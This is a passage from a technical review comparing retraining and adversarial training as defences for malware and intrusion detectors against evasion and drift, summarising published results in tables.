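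The study did not test whether an attacker could delay retraining or waste the analysts' time. With a limit of 500 files a month, an attacker might upload 500 strange but harmless programs to push real malware out of the queue. Limiting the number of files from each source would make this harder.

Drift detectors can also help against evasion. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) cites research in which an existing drift detector unexpectedly recognised adversarial malware. Operators could supplement the detector's ranking by sending analysts a random sample of files, which an attacker cannot avoid by making a file look typical. But random checks are inefficient. If analysts examined 62 of the 6,212 new Windows files at random, a single evasive file would have only a 1% chance of being among them.

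## Retraining compared with adversarial training

Random checks can find only the evasions that attackers have already sent. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the detector first and trains it on the attacks that evade it.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a version that works with any kind of classifier:

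1. Train the classifier on ordinary labelled data.
2. Attack the current classifier, starting from each malicious example in the training data.
3. Add every new successful attack to the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Retrain on the enlarged data and return to step 2, until the attack produces nothing new.

They call this procedure retraining, and they write in their abstract that "retraining significantly boosts robustness to evasion attacks". Every example the procedure adds comes from the defender's own attack, so it needs no fresh data, and the quoted claim does not support updating on fresh data.

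The defender here repeats the attack after every round, unlike an operator who retrains on caught attacks, so the training data reflect the model's current weaknesses.

The guarantee concerns adversarial risk, which is the classifier's total loss when every attacker responds to it. Let O(θ, x) be the input an attacker sends in place of x when the classifier has parameters θ. If evasion isn't worthwhile, O(θ, x) is just x. The adversarial risk is

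Σ over benign x of L(θ, x, benign) + Σ over malicious x of L(θ, O(θ, x), malicious) + a penalty on large parameters

When the loop ends, the training data contain each malicious file and all the attacks made from it in earlier rounds. The last round of the attack produced nothing new, so the data already include whatever the attacker would send against the final classifier.

Suppose the final classifier has a loss of 0.1 on the original file and losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on three altered copies. Together they add 1.0 to the training loss. If the attacker would now send the third copy, the file adds only 0.4 to the adversarial risk. Because losses are never negative, no file can add more to the adversarial risk than to the training loss, so the total adversarial risk can't exceed the total training loss. Ordinary training on the enlarged data therefore minimises an upper bound on the adversarial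 risk.

The proof requires the loop to run until no new attacks appear, which took 5 to 20 rounds in the experiments. The defender also can't delete old attacks or give them less weight, for example to rebalance malicious and benign examples. Most importantly, O has to match what real attackers do. For many models of evasion, finding the best attack is computationally intractable, and the bound doesn't cover an attacker who finds a better attack than the defender did.

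Li, Vorobeychik and Chen also prove a weaker bound for a defender whose search sometimes misses the best attack. With 1,000 malicious files and a search that misses the best attack 1% of the time, their formula adds about 19 errors to the bound at 95% confidence. Restarting the search from more random points makes misses less frequent.

Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers only the training data, not malware that appears later. If the final training loss is high, the bound guarantees little.

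The researchers' method did nearly as well as an exact one on the Enron emails, with each email reduced to 30 yes-or-no features, and ran much faster. The exact method can't handle more than about 30 features, far fewer than most security classifiers use.

### Hardened PDF and Android detectors

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) used this loop to harden detectors of malicious PDF files. Its main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real file. EvadeML keeps the variants that the detector scores as most benign and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still do harm. It has access to the detector's scores but not its parameters or gradients.

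The researchers hardened each detector in two ways. One used EvadeML itself on 40 malicious files, and the other used an attack that changed the feature values directly. They then ran new EvadeML attacks against each hardened detector, starting from 100 other files. All the results below come from these new attacks and show the share of files that failed to evade detection.

| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on EvadeML | Trained in feature space |
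|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFRate-R (file content) | 2% | 96% | 100% |

For SL2013, the loop took ten rounds, and EvadeML began to fail clearly only after the sixth. A defender who stopped after two or three rounds would have gained much less.

Feature-space training fell well short on the two detectors that read a file's structure, but it did slightly better than EvadeML on PDFRate-R. The choice of features also mattered a great deal. When Tong and colleagues converted PDFRate's features to yes-or-no values, EvadeML failed on all 100 files, even though the detector had no adversarial training.

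The detectors trained on EvadeML often failed against other attacks. Most of them caught nothing under MalGAN, an attack that only adds features to a malicious file. PDFRate-R caught only about 30% of files that hid certain keywords by writing them in a numeric code.

Feature-space training worked better when the simulated attacker couldn't alter "conserved" features, which a real attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. SL2013 has 8 of these among its 6,087 features. Holding conserved features fixed during training raised robustness to EvadeML to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost. Both classifiers also caught every file altered by MalGAN.

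Hardening PDFRate-R with feature-space training lowered its AUC on ordinary files from over 99.9% to slightly under 99%. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. Performance fell most at settings with very few false alarms, which most operators need.

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, repeated the comparison on Android with Drebin, a well-known set of features, using both an SVM and a neural network. One of their attacks renames the tags that request permissions in an app's manifest, so the detector no longer sees the requests. A second version renames a random selection, and a different attack encrypts text in the app's code. These are the detection rates on 100 altered apps:

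| Classifier and attack | No adversarial training | Trained on the same attack | Trained in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, all permissions | 42% | 88% | 53% |
| SVM, random permissions | 47% | 84% | 59% |
| Neural network, all permissions | 61% | 88% | 50% |
| Neural network, random permissions | 59% | 81% | 51% |
| Neural network, encrypted text | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The feature-space results come from the same kind of search that Tong and colleagues used. Feature-space training lowered the neural network's detection by 8 points in one test and 11 in another. With 100 apps, 8 points is eight apps, and the two attacks are closely related, so this is only modest evidence of harm. The much larger gains from training on the real attack are harder to attribute to chance.

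These attacks make their changes without consulting the detector, although the permission attack exploits the heavy weight Drebin gives to permissions. They don't become outdated when the model changes, so training on one of them a single time can keep working for as long as attackers use the same trick. But training on the text-encryption attack didn't improve the neural network at all, so even training on the exact attack used in the test doesn't guarantee a gain.

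### When the defender trains on the wrong attack

Recent work on intrusion detectors gives further reason to doubt feature-space training. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied one feature-space and one problem-space attack to normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled network. They question hardening detectors with feature-space changes, especially when the attacker alters the traffic before the extractor computes the features. Denial of service was the only type of intrusion they tested, so the result may not hold for botnets or password guessing.

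In an earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras used the same benchmark as elShehaby and Matrawy's daily retraining test. They used FGSM and two related iterative attacks to generate about 3.5 million altered flows against three neural networks, then added these flows to the training data and retrained each network. They did not keep generating attacks and retraining until new attacks failed, so the theoretical bound doesn't apply.

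The researchers then ran five new attacks that learn from repeated queries and could change only 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each. Averaged over the attacks and detectors, the success rate fell from about 23% to 17% when the detectors only had to separate malicious traffic from benign, and from about 20% to 13% when they also had to identify the type of intrusion. The paper's text gives 5.78% and 6.70% as the final success rates, but its charts show that these are the reductions, in percentage points. One attack became 12.5 percentage points more successful against one of the hardened networks.

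Between 38% and 53% of the attacks that had fooled a single network before hardening still fooled it afterwards. In elShehaby and Matrawy's test of a neural network under PGD, about a fifth of the evasions still worked after one day of retraining on fresh data. The two results are not directly comparable because the tests used different models, attacks and limits. Both figures also cover only attacks made before the model was updated.

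A stronger training attack can make hardening more general. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to disguise Android malware with code taken from benign apps. Detectors hardened with this attack kept the success rates of both it and an older attack, APG, below 17%. Detectors hardened with APG were more than five times as vulnerable to the new attack.

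In the PDF results, training on one powerful attack gave little protection against others. The Android result probably differs because both attacks drew on the same collection of code fragments and only chose among them differently. When McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker a wider range of changes than the defender had trained on, the detectors became less robust.

Li and colleagues attacked monthly versions of the Windows detector AdvDA and found that training it on PGD's pixel changes gave no protection against MalGuise, which rewrites real programs. Training it on MalGuise left it fully vulnerable to PGD.

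The defender may also struggle to generate enough training attacks. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given malware file may have no functioning variant that evades the detector. Even when such variants exist, a search may run out of time before finding them. The problem is worse for a new malware campaign because the defender has only a few files to start from.

### Does a hardened detector age?

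Adversarial training uses altered versions of malware already in the training set. It does not add malware families that appear later, so an adversarially trained detector should lose accuracy over time much as an ordinary one does.

The closest thing to a direct comparison with fresh-data retraining is McFadden and colleagues' test on three years of Android apps. The fresh-data method was active learning, in which experts regularly label selected new apps and the operator retrains on them. Performance on unaltered apps was measured with a score based on area under time (AUT). *DRMD* (2025) defines AUT for a performance measure P over N test periods as

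AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [P(Xₖ₊₁) + P(Xₖ)]/2

where Xₖ is the data from period k. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive periods has an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so one that starts well but ages quickly gets a poor result.

With active learning alone, the detector had a clean score of 49.8 out of 100, but the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time when the attacker had full access to the detector and 88.5% when the attacker saw only its labels. Adversarial training without updates allowed almost no successful attacks, but the clean score was only 29.5. The low attack success rate may make this outdated detector look more robust than it is, because the measure excludes malware that the detector already misses.

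The researchers also hardened a detector and then updated it with ordinary active learning. Clean performance recovered, but about a fifth of attacks now succeeded. This is consistent with the loss of robustness in image classifiers after updates, though the Android detector kept most of its protection. A modified method, robust active learning, held the attack success rate to 0.6% under full access. Its clean score was 49.0, only 0.8 points lower than with ordinary active learning. This suggests that the low score of 29.5 came mostly from the lack of updates, not from hardening.

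However, the attacker in this test could keep trying changes on the updated detector, but its strategy for choosing them dated from the original training period. That old strategy still succeeded almost every time against ordinary active learning, which makes that result more worrying. The 0.6% figure is also less reassuring, because an attacker who learned a new strategy against the latest hardened version might do better.

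The same study suggests that an attack strategy stays effective longer than the individual attacks made with it. Over 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, applying a strategy learned on the surrogate to the target succeeded 82% more often than sending the target the files that had fooled the surrogate. The surrogates were different models, not earlier versions of the targets. But if the result also holds when a model is updated, a test that only replays saved files, as elShehaby and Matrawy's did with saved feature values, will underestimate the success of an attacker who reapplies the old strategy.

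No published study appears to have run both fresh-data retraining and adversarial training on the same data stream and trained a new attack against every version of each. Daily retraining of the intrusion detectors was not compared with adversarial training.

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on repeated hardening. They fine-tuned each monthly version of AdvDA on generated attacks. Without this step, the PGD attack always succeeded and the MalGuise attack succeeded 13% of the time.

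| Attacks added after each update | Lowest success rate reported | Effect on ordinary detection |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on older and recent samples | PGD, 3.2% | Varied with the method |
| MalGuise on recent malware only | MalGuise, 5.1% | About the same as before |
| MalGuise on older and recent malware | MalGuise, 3.2% | 32–44% drop |

Against PGD, the defender had to attack both older and recent samples, because attacking only the recent ones still let PGD succeed 28.6% of the time. Against MalGuise, attacking only recent malware was enough. Adding older malware lowered the success rate by less than two more percentage points, badly damaged ordinary detection and required 76.8 times the resources for training.

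Periodic adversarial training can preserve both clean detection and robustness, at least over five monthly updates and against the attack used in training. But the operator has to repeat it after every update, and poorly chosen training examples can do more harm than good.

### Whether real attackers justify the cost

elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that most operators of intrusion detectors need such defences. Besides the extra computation and the loss of accuracy, adversarial training requires expertise and continuous maintenance. They cite earlier work in which Apruzzese and colleagues, together with people from industry, summed up the situation as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." That group could not identify a real attacker who had.

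They also argue that an attacker who can freely query an intrusion detector doesn't need advanced mathematics, because the attacker could try changes until one worked. They add that this much access would be a more serious problem for the company than a weak classifier. If they are right, the company might do better to spend its hardening budget on labelling, faster updates or better access controls.

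Trial and error is also a form of evasion. According to research cited in *Trident*, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, see which products detect them, and change the code until none do. EvadeML automates a similar search. McFadden and colleagues' attack needs only the labels "benign" and "malicious" from its target, and it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors.

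The small number of known gradient-based attacks is also weak evidence that evasion is rare, because an analyst who finds a disguised file usually can't tell whether its author used gradients, a search program or manual trial and error. The industry view is therefore a reason not to harden a detector only with FGSM or PGD. It is a weaker reason not to train on realistic changes to files, such as the renamed permissions in the Drebin tests.

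For intrusion detectors, the disagreement is mostly about whether attackers can learn the detector's decisions. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can infer them from whether the target replies. This is plausible if the system blocks suspicious connections, but much less so if it only alerts security staff, as elShehaby and Matrawy expect.

When attackers must query the live system, monitoring their queries may take less effort than hardening the classifier. Zhang and colleagues added a check that blocks an address after it sends too many similar flows. In the malicious-or-benign test, the average attack success rate fell to about 5%, compared with 17% after adversarial training alone. The check can't help when attackers test on their own copy of the product.

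The case for adversarial training is strongest for malware scanners that anyone can buy or query, and weaker for a private intrusion detector that reveals little to attackers. Operators still need to update both regularly, because adversarially trained models also become outdated.

### The three methods side by side

In this table, "measured" means at least one experiment tested the point, "inferred" means it follows from the method or from related results, and "unknown" means the evidence is insufficient for a good answer. The experiments used different detectors and attacks, so the numbers in a row can't be used to rank the methods.

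| | Fresh-data retraining | Retraining on caught attacks | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated attacks | Measured: often weaker. A neural network's misses under PGD fell from 49.9% to 10.4% in a day. | Measured: often weaker. A spam filter's accuracy on a test set with altered mail rose from 69.7% to 94.5%. | Measured: partly blocked. 38–53% still fooled single intrusion detectors. |
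| Current attacks | Measured: strong attacks still work. PGD hid every file tested from an updated detector. Any benefit against weaker attacks is unknown. | Measured: mixed. Accuracy under attack rose by 6–14 points on one dataset and fell slightly on another. | Measured: large gains against the training attack, such as 16% to 96%, but sometimes none against others. |
| Blind attacks | Unknown: wider margins might help. | Inferred: should help once analysts have labelled enough examples of the change. | Measured: mixed. Detection rose from 42% to 88% for one nearly blind attack and did not change for another. |
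| Drift | Measured: usually restores detection. | Inferred: helps if the update also includes ordinary recent data. | Measured: doesn't replace updates. The clean score was 29.5 without them and 49.0 with robust updates. |
| Clean accuracy | Measured: usually better on new data, with some old malware newly missed. | Measured: slight loss on a spam filter's earlier mail. | Measured: from almost no loss to a 32–44% drop in detection. |
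| Need for an attack model | Inferred: none. | Inferred: none, but someone has to find and label the evasions. | Measured: essential, and protection weakens when attackers can make changes the defender left out. |
| Cost | Inferred: ordinary training plus a steady supply of labels. | Measured: 16–24 hours per confirmed threat in one automated system. | Measured: up to 76.8 times the training cost for one variant, repeated at each update. |
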